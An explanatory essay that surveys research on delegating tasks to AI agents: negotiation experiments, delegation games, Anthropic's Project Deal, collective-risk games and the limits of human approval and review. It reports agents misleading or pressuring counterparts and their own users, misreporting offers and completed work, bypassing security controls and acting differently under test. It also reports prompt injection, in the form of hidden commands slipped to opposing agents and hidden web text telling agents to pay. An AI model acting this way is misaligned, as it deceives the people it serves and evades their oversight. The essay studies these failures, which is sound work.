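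Researchers often save money by having language models play the users, but this is risky when the research question is about types of user. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in settings that included a hiring negotiation, and found that the effects often differed. On one measure, language models rated people as having achieved more of their goals, while the people themselves thought they had achieved less.

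### When the wording makes little difference

Other studies have found that people can change an instruction a lot and get about the same result. The blogger dgallitelli reports that in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market where AI agents traded employees' belongings for them, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reached a similar result in 1,049 games in which one agent held some money and another asked for it. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in how much it gave, and which agent asked explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, these figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the request changed the conversation but not the outcome.

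This need not contradict the car experiment, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on what else the researchers allowed to vary. Imas and colleagues held the car, the goal and the model constant and let hundreds of people write whole playbooks, so the results could depend on little else. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* compared fifteen different agents but changed only a single clause of the request. Each study mostly found a large effect from the factor it varied most. Neither shows how much instructions matter in general, and in a real market both the instructions and the models would vary.

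In the games about money, the researchers also told the agent holding the money to keep it, and a polite or moving appeal could do little against that instruction. The result is evidence that the asker's wording matters little, but it doesn't show what would happen if the holder had different instructions. The researchers say they want to test this next.

Instructions about tone probably also have different effects from instructions about substance. Telling an agent to be tough changes how it writes its messages, while telling it to open at $18,500, raise its offer in steps of $200 and walk away above $20,500 changes what it offers. A user who adds "be aggressive" to an otherwise empty playbook has told the agent very little about what to do.

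An agent's tone can have opposing effects that an average hides. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached agreement more often than dominant agents but got a smaller share when they did. In negotiations where the two sides could make trades that benefited both, warm agents still did better overall because they closed more deals.

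Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and gets 45% of the value when it does, while a dominant agent reaches a deal 60% of the time and gets 60%. Both average 36% of the value across all negotiations. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that tone has no effect, even though it changed both how often the agents reached a deal and on what terms. Which agent a principal should prefer depends on how bad it would be to end up without a deal, so a shop that is about to run out of boxes should choose the warm one.

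Many entrants in the competition assumed that ruthless agents would win, but MIT Sloan (2026) reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. A careful instruction can therefore backfire if its author has the wrong theory of the task. Some successful entries owed little to the agent's personality. MIT Sloan also lists two technical strategies that worked well: having the agent reason step by step, and slipping hidden commands to the other side's agent.

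### Data from people who give no instructions

Sometimes the most important input comes from people who don't think they are instructing anything. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans* (2025), Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen studied Uber using patents and interviews with drivers and passengers. Uber's algorithms delegate tasks to drivers, which makes the algorithms the principals in Baird and Maruping's framework. According to the study, the algorithms can delegate only by drawing on inputs from many people.

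The researchers call this *distributed delegation*. They argue that at Uber, each of the framework's three mechanisms (appraising the other party, distributing the task and coordinating the work) is collective and hybrid, with many algorithms and people contributing. This could work through ordinary features of the app. Passengers' ratings help to appraise a driver, a passenger's request creates the task, and the movements of drivers' phones help to coordinate the trip. A passenger who gives a driver four stars is probably thinking about the ride just finished, not about who should get the next one.

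Stelmaszak and colleagues argue that this challenges theories that describe algorithms as newly autonomous from humans. They place involvement on a continuum from people to algorithms, and argue that an algorithm's capacity to delegate depends on what people feed into it.

The challenge succeeds against the strongest claim, that algorithms start and manage delegation without people. Without requests, ratings or locations, Uber would have no rides to assign and no basis for choosing a driver. The challenge is less convincing against the weaker and more common claim that the algorithm decides. A human taxi dispatcher also depends on callers and on drivers who radio in their positions, but the dispatcher still decides which taxi to send. Someone who depends on others for information can still have a great deal of discretion over how to use it.

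The type of evidence also limits what the study can establish about how far people influence the outcome. Patents describe ideas that a company may never have built, and drivers and passengers can describe only the parts of the system they encounter. These sources are good for showing which human inputs the design calls for, but they can't show how much a given rating changes the next assignment, which one would need to know to judge that influence.

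People can also supply input without influencing the goal. Köbis and colleagues mention profit-maximizing ride-hailing algorithms that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing, the higher fares that apply when cars are scarce. The scheme depended on drivers' movements, but the drivers had not chosen its purpose. The company supplied the goal, the drivers and passengers supplied the data, and the algorithm worked out the means. A driver who turns down a badly paid trip gives the system data about what drivers will accept, but has no way to add that fares should be higher.

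## Agents that deal with other people's agents

Two mail-order shops buy boxes from the same supplier, which is running late before Christmas. Either shop can pay $50 for priority delivery. If only one pays, it gains $80 in extra sales, while the other shop moves back in the queue and loses $80. If both pay, the queue stays as it was and each shop has wasted $50.

Suppose each owner has an agent that pursues exactly its owner's goals and never miscalculates. Paying earns a shop $30 if the other shop doesn't pay, and limits its loss to $50 instead of $80 if the other does. Both agents therefore pay, and both owners end up $50 worse off than if neither had. Neither owner can fix this alone with a better instruction, because an owner who forbids the payment loses $80 if the other shop still pays. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

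### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, built a general theory of such cases. A *delegation game* has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. It consists of

D = (S, u, û),

where S is the set of combinations of actions the agents can take, u gives the agents' payoffs from each combination, and û gives the principals' payoffs. The agents act on u, but û is what matters to the people they work for.

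In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, along the beach. A car gets a payoff of 6 for route A and 2 for route B. If both cars take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have separate payoffs.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Payoffs of cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs of passengers 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
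| A | A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

A car gets a payoff of 3 on A and 2 on B if the other car takes A, and 6 on A and 0 on B if the other takes B. Each car does better on A either way, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 by splitting up, but the car on B would get only 2, so they would have to take turns for both to come out ahead.

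The passengers do even worse, averaging 2.5 with both cars on A when they could have averaged 5. But this loss is a problem of control rather than cooperation, because car 1 represents its passenger's preferences incorrectly. Passenger 1 likes the beach and never does better on A, while passenger 2 never does better on B. Both would have had their best outcome if each car had taken its own passenger's preferred route.

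Better cooperation between the cars wouldn't reliably fix this. The cars average 4 whichever one takes the beach road, but the passengers average 5 if car 1 takes it and only 3 if car 2 does.

### Four measures and a bound

Sourbut and colleagues measure control and cooperation separately and divide each into alignment (the agents' goals) and capability (how well they pursue them). All four measures run from 0 to 1.

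| Measure | What it captures | In the car example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual alignment (IA) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 1/3 for car 1, 5/6 for car 2 |
| Individual capability (IC) | How close an agent comes to its best response to what the others do | 1 for a car that takes A |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How closely the agents' preferences match the interests of all the agents together | 1/3 |
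| Collective capability (CC) | How far the agents improve on what self-interest alone would produce | 0 if both take A, 1 if they split up |

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and the principal's rescaled payoffs. Rescaling is necessary because doubling all of someone's payoffs doesn't change what they prefer. In the example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract 3, the midpoint of everyone's payoffs, and divide by the largest number left. In the order of the first table, car 1's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The distance is the largest gap between them, which is 4/3 in the third row, so car 1's alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

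Their first results show that principals can do terribly even when some of these measures are perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma with perfectly aligned and capable agents, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full range between the best and worst conceivable averages. Nearly identical preferences don't prevent this. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, an airline pays two travelers for identical lost suitcases according to the lower of their claims, with a small bonus for whoever claimed less. Each does better by slightly undercutting the other, so perfect agents end up claiming the minimum.

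The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. If L is the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they got, then

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from misaligned agents, where n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The bracket adds the agents' own losses from individual mistakes to their losses from failing to cooperate. In it, w⋆ is the best average payoff the agents could reach, w₀ is the worst average payoff at which no agent could gain by changing only its own action, and w_ε is the figure corresponding to w₀ for agents that make mistakes. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.

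The remainder R arises because agents may give some principals more weight than others. Passenger 1's payoffs range only from 2 to 4, while both cars' payoffs range from 0 to 6. Even if car 1 ranked outcomes exactly as its passenger does, two cars maximizing their joint total would give that passenger's preferences three times too much weight. Perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities therefore guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

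Collective alignment separately limits the gap between the best achievable average (4 for the cars) and the average if everyone could have their favorite outcome at once (6).

The theory assumes that each principal has one agent and delegates fully to it, but many products break both assumptions. A Dot asks its user before taking sensitive actions, and an agent may pass part of its task to other agents. The theory also doesn't focus on how principals choose agents in response to one another's choices. The upper bound becomes looser in larger games. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate from limited observations than capability, so the cooperative skill that the two shops' agents lack is hard to test for in advance.

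Collective capability is anything that lets agents escape the trap, including communication, binding commitments, norms and institutions. The agents could agree not to pay for priority if the agreement were enforceable, or the supplier could stop selling priority.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a small real market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers, and it published the results in April 2026. Its AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking their owners for approval. Anthropic adds that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

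The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee, whose agent had learned their taste but not what they already owned, received a snowboard identical to their own.

The agents that made those 186 deals all used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of these, it randomly gave about half the employees an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model.

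| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These price differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

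Because a better price for one side is a worse price for the other, most of the price advantage would presumably have disappeared if every employee had switched to Opus, yet everyone would have been paying for the more expensive model. This resembles the case where both shops buy priority.

Employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with either end meaning unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. But an average near the middle can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, so these averages are weaker evidence than they seem. The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, without knowing which model had represented them. With so few people, this is consistent with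 anything from no preference to a fairly strong preference for Opus.

Asking for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect on prices and didn't significantly change the chance of a sale. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. An asking price is also an instruction, but about substance rather than tone. The null result is less reliable than the model comparison, because employees chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. Anthropic notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions*, where results depended heavily on who wrote the instructions.

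The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their coworkers, which probably made them more trusting and their agents' task easier than in an ordinary market. Nobody was trying to manipulate the other side's agent, though a business might. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

### Bargaining by consent

The priority payments did harm because one shop could push the other back without its consent. In a bargain, either side can refuse, so selfish agents are less dangerous. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and specially written "Bayesian" programs in a game where players traded colored chips. The Bayesian programs estimated how much the other players valued each chip and proposed the trade that would benefit themselves most. The other players often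 rejected these proposals, but groups of Bayesian programs still achieved 74–80% of the possible gains from trade, more than any other kind of group.

In the medium-difficulty version, language models reached up to 62% and people 59%. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of it usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer, but other people refused them more often. Each kind of player dealt only with its own kind, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a generous agent meets a greedy one. The models also date from 2024.

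Consent protects a principal only if the agent judges offers well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search system gave each customer's agent the three best matches. They did worse with ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

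All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may show less of this bias. If the bias persists, a seller's agent serves its principal best by replying before it has worked out a good offer, so buyers as a group get worse offers.

A shop that will deal with the same supplier next year also has to consider the impression its agent leaves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition in which agents rated the experience of negotiating more highly when the other agent was warm.

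### When the user is present

In most of these experiments, the agent gets its instructions and then works without further input from the user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what changes when the user stays involved, using 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one condition, both agents worked from written preferences. In another, one agent had a user, played by another language model, who briefed it, answered its questions and had to consent to the final deal.

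Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The increase was largest in games about a single price or how to split $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Earnings did not improve significantly in the two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. So a user's involvement seems to help an agent claim a larger share more than it helps both sides find a better deal.

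The agents' conduct also got worse. The share that misled or improperly pressured the other side, or brought in terms outside the negotiation, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. Agents were also much more likely to present their user's flexible preferences as fixed limits (17.35%, up from 2.92%). One user described a target as "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

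In 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled or improperly pressured their own users, mostly by misreporting what the other side had offered. Rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct was associated with higher payouts, so it looks more like error than strategy.

Users who answered every question with a message such as "I'll leave it to you" got no financial benefit, but agents still misled or pressured them in 8.6% of negotiations. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Owners who want to be consulted but never say anything useful may therefore be misled or pressured without gaining any money. Real users might notice more of this than simulated ones, or react differently to it.

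### Delegation and shared risks

Researchers use the *collective-risk game* to study losses that depend on what a whole group does. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability p.

Contributing a fair share leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is only 4 units, so the group should reach the target. At p = 0.1 it is 36, so the group does better by taking the risk. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5.

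Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, had people play this game with p = 0.9. In one version, 90 participants each chose one of five simple programs to play for them. These groups cooperated more than groups of people who played for themselves. Cooperation also rose when 48 other participants set their program's rules themselves, which suggests that the first result was not due only to the choice of programs, four of which contributed at least sometimes.

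Delegation may have helped because it makes people choose a policy for the whole game in advance, so they can't stop contributing out of anger partway through. The benefit was smaller when three people played alongside three programs, and people tended to assume that the programs contributed less. The evidence is limited because only 15 groups chose a program and eight set their own rules, and the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment.

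Language models cooperate in this game too, but often regardless of whether it helps. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models contributed roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk. At p = 0.1, each player in a group that does this gives up 16 of the 36 units they could otherwise expect. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose money. Several models could identify the more profitable strategy when asked, yet kept contributing about the same amount.

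The prompt explains part of this, because it said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the players' goal. Neutral wording made no difference, but telling models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

Always contributing exactly one's share is also risky when the agents in a group behave differently. If five agents contribute 20 units each and the sixth skips the last round, the pool stops at 118, two units short of the target, and everyone may lose everything. Huynh and colleagues found that this often happened when they put different models in the same group.

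Other models have the opposite fault. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor. Free-riding is the expected behavior of an agent that pursues only its own principal's payoff. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, such an agent has high individual capability and low collective capability.

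Users may encourage such agents without meaning to, because whoever contributes less within a group ends up with more, whether or not the group reaches its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when people copy whichever model earns most. When the population was a single six-player group, the model that contributed least prevailed and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, the model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, presumably because groups with too many low contributors kept losing everything.

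## Authority, approval and supervision

Someone who doesn't want an agent to overpay or free-ride on their behalf can insist on approving what it does. Suppose the agent sends the shop's owner 50 requests a day, and the owner approves them all but reads only five. The agent is then effectively making the other 45 decisions, even though the owner formally makes all 50.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced terms for this difference in 1997. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. The owner has formal authority over every request and real authority over about a tenth of them. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that chooses which options to present, and how to describe them, can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs off.

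A tenth is only a rough estimate of how much the owner controls. If the five requests the owner reads are the largest orders, they may cover most of the money. But an owner who reads only the agent's one-line summaries may control less than a tenth.

### The principal-agent problem

Like people who use AI agents, employers rarely check everything done on their behalf, and principal-agent theory explains how they cope. The problem it describes requires a delegate who knows things the employer doesn't, has different aims, and is hard to monitor. If any one of these conditions is missing, most of the problem disappears. For example, an owner has little need to monitor an assistant who wants exactly what the owner wants.

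Suppose a supplier offers a human purchasing assistant a $20 gift for choosing a worse offer. The owner checks a random share m of the orders, and an assistant who gets caught loses a job worth F dollars more than the next best one. If the assistant cares only about money, honesty pays when

mF ≥ g,

where g is the value of the gift. If F is $1,000, the owner has to check only one order in 50. The threat of a check keeps the assistant honest on the other 49, so an employer can have real authority over decisions that they never read.

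An AI agent has no wage to lose, so F is zero and no rate of checking satisfies the condition. Reading five of 50 requests may catch faults in those five, but it does not improve the other 45.

The owner can still learn about the agent from checks. If the owner reads 100 randomly chosen requests over a month and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence, by a statistical shortcut called the rule of three). This helps the owner decide whether to keep using the agent. But a rate of 3% would mean one or two bad requests a day, and the estimate holds only if the owner recognizes faults when reading them. An update to the model could also make the estimate invalid.

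The rest of the theory fits AI agents better, since they know things their users don't and watching them takes time. It is less clear whether their aims diverge from their users' aims. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. They put more weight on flaws in training, where developers reward something slightly different from what they want, or a model learns to score well without doing the task.

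*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that employees learn the reasons behind their instructions by working in an organization, and that managers can check their understanding by talking to them. Neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to write the reasons down in advance. In the shop, the rule "no automatic renewal" would miss a two-year minimum purchase. The reason, "The lease ends in the spring, and I don't want to be tied to anything after that," covers both.

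The company that runs the agent does respond to money, and decides some of what the agent will recommend. Park calls this *stacked delegation*, because the user delegates to a system whose limits the company has already set. Park tested whether changing the context could reverse a model's recommendation in 20 scenarios with two options each. Meta's Llama was much less flexible after alignment training, which companies use to make models safer and more honest. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid.

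Park also calculates how far a model's behavior has to move before it reverses a recommendation. If the model normally recommends an option with probability p, the required shift is at least

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)],

using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. A user's prompt can shift the model only as far as its training allows. Some of this rigidity is desirable, since a safety rule is of little use if anyone can talk the model out of it. But it does mean that a user's formal right to set the agent's priorities may not come with the power to do so.

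### Deciding how much to hand over

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose fitting the amount of supervision to the task. Two of the characteristics they consider are *verifiability*, or how cheaply someone can check the result, and *reversibility*, or how far someone can undo it. Applied to the shop, their approach might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
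| **Easy to check** | Sorting receipts by month: let the agent run | Paying an invoice that should match an order: check automatically before paying |
| **Hard to check** | Drafting product descriptions: look at a few afterward | Signing a year's contract: read it first, or keep the decision |

They also consider how much is at stake, how uncertain the task is, and how far success depends on taste. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, they accept that elaborate safeguards would take more effort than the task is worth.

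When a result is hard to check, they recommend *contract-first decomposition*. The principal, or an agent acting for the principal, keeps dividing the task until someone can verify the result of each part. Buying packaging, for example, could be divided into collecting three written quotes, extracting the length and renewal terms from each, and confirming that the total is under $2,000. Anyone can check these parts against the documents. It is harder to divide up the question of whether the contract suits this particular shop, and a contract could pass every check and still be unsuitable.

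*Span of control*, a term from management research, is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too much, but they don't offer a number. They also worry that people develop a zone of indifference of their own and start approving requests without thinking. They propose adding friction selectively, so that routine actions go through without interruption while uncertain or critical ones require the person to give a reason or step in. If the system asked too often, people would stop paying attention, as they do with constant alarms.

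The paper proposes a framework based on research about human organizations and earlier software, but doesn't test it on people supervising agents. Experiments are needed to show whether selective friction makes people more careful, whether dividing up tasks loses something important, and whether the benefits of the extra checks outweigh their drawbacks.

### Delegation chains

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. The shop's agent could ask a second agent to collect quotes, and that agent could ask a third to translate one from German. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread down such a *delegation chain* if each agent passes requests along without questioning them.

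If each of three links is faithful to the request 95% of the time, the whole chain is faithful

0.95³ ≈ 0.86,

or about 86% of the time. With ten links, the figure is about 60%. This assumes that mistakes at different links are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a check at every link caught half the mistakes, three links would be about 93% faithful. Agents built on the same model may misread the same requests, which would make the chain more faithful than this calculation suggests. But a checker built on that model would probably misread them too.

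The owner can't realistically inspect the translating agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the one below it and send a signed report up the chain, so the owner only has to monitor how well the first agent checks. This would catch a bad translation, but it may not catch the first agent misunderstanding the owner's request, because the agents below it would have done exactly what it asked.

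They also want permissions to shrink at each step. The shop's agent may need the owner's card, but the agent that collects quotes needs only to write to suppliers, and the translating agent needs only one document. If S₀ is what the owner allows and S₁, S₂ and so on are what successive agents receive, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …,

meaning that no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have. This helps against the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing valid credentials. A supplier's web page might contain hidden text telling visiting agents to pay a deposit, but an agent without the card couldn't do it.

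Existing tools don't handle this well. OAuth, a common standard for letting one application use an account in another, uses a token that lists what the application may do. *Overlaying Governance* explains that a token is fixed once a server issues it, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. It proposes checking the whole chain each time an agent acts instead. Its proofs and speed tests suggest that software can enforce such limits, but they don't show that users will choose sensible ones. A narrow permission also doesn't help an agent understand its task.

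### Looking without seeing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when they check its work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described approving commands without reading them and checking less after an agent had done well. Then 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functionality.

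Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Most participants checked the code, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
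| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. A supervisor's stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the work. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

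Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but possibly not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. After learning how they had done, participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

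The 39% figure isn't a general rate. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and at least one participant tried less hard because nothing was at stake. The result also depends on who is supervising, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The shop owner knows the shop well but is probably a beginner at reading supply contracts.

The most serious agent failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of them. Failures rated more severe tended to be rated less noticeable (a rank correlation of −0.61). Users rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and misreporting completed work as severe and hard to notice. They rated unnecessary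 requests for permission among the least serious.

These ratings are impressions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who had experienced a failure found it less severe and easier to notice than people who were imagining it. Experience may have reassured them, or they may not know about the failures they missed.

### What people want to approve

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files and send messages. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes but scored only 2.40. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, which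 the student could still check, whereas nobody could take back the email.

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One wanted a chance to review the message despite having told the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call it *delegation regret* when people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked before acting.

The researchers attribute the reaction to actions that are irreversible and visible to others, but acknowledge that the email task also differed in other ways. Quality may be one of them, since students rated the email least successful, at 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. Some of the demand for approval may have come from seeing a mediocre email sent.

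*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found more interest in handing over communication. It asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%, and chose something in between in the rest. Support for full automation was highest for communication, at 25% of answers.

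This doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' reactions. The communication scenarios included translation and scheduling appointments, which are less personal than writing to a professor. In addition, the respondents only imagined delegating, while the students saw an email being sent without their approval.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want *bounded autonomy*, where the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the final say. But when they asked an open-ended question about how the AI should do the task, only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding its work. Many more people might have wanted an approval step if the researchers had asked about one. Still, a product that includes this step only when users request it would leave most of them without it.

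### What supervisors do at work

Supervision is recorded in detail in software development because developers usually propose changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which colleagues can review before the changes take effect. Reviewers have more to read as users delegate whole tasks to coding agents more often. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users delegated a whole task in 27% of interactions with its coding agent in January 2025 and 39% that August.

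*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those made with AI. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. The similar decline in both groups suggests that reviewers became busier or less thorough with all code, not just code written by AI.

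Developers have also begun to delegate code review to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had AI write comments for them to handle, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously.

The best evidence that less human supervision need not cause visible harm comes from a single software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers, whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for other changes at the company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI.

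Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. If a comment is a sign that someone engaged with the code, people's real authority over it fell by nearly half. This measure is crude because a reviewer can read the code carefully and have no comments.

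Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, and so did the rate of later fixes. Perhaps the lost comments had prevented few serious problems, or automated review caught the same ones. The harm also may not have appeared yet, because developers revert a change only when someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. Since the company's total number of pull requests tripled, a constant share means about three times as many reverted changes.

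This challenges the view that people must read everything. But the company was an unusually favorable case because it had modern tools and no limits on AI use. Its developers can also often test their code automatically and restore an earlier version, while the shop owner has no such test for a bad contract and can't undo signing one.

### What a final approval step achieves

An approval step stops an action until somebody agrees to it. How many faults it prevents depends on how often that person reads the request and how often reading leads them to fix a fault. If r is the share of requests they read and c is their chance of fixing a fault in a request they read, the step prevents a share

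r × c

of all faults, assuming that they choose what to read at random. For an owner who reads five requests out of 50 and does as well as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, this is 0.1 × 0.39, or about one fault in 25.

The owner cannot realistically read everything. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded, and at that rate 50 requests would take nine hours. The average includes time spent instructing the agent, so reading alone should be quicker, but the owner would still have little time left to run the shop.

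Choosing which requests to read helps much more. Suppose that only five of the day's requests could do lasting harm, and that the agent handles the other 45 within fixed limits, such as a delegation envelope. By reading those five, the owner could stop 39% of the harmful faults instead of 4%, for the same amount of reading. With only five requests to approve, the owner might also be less likely to approve them automatically. But someone has to identify those five in advance, and if the agent sorts them, it regains some of the authority that the approval step was meant to give the owner.

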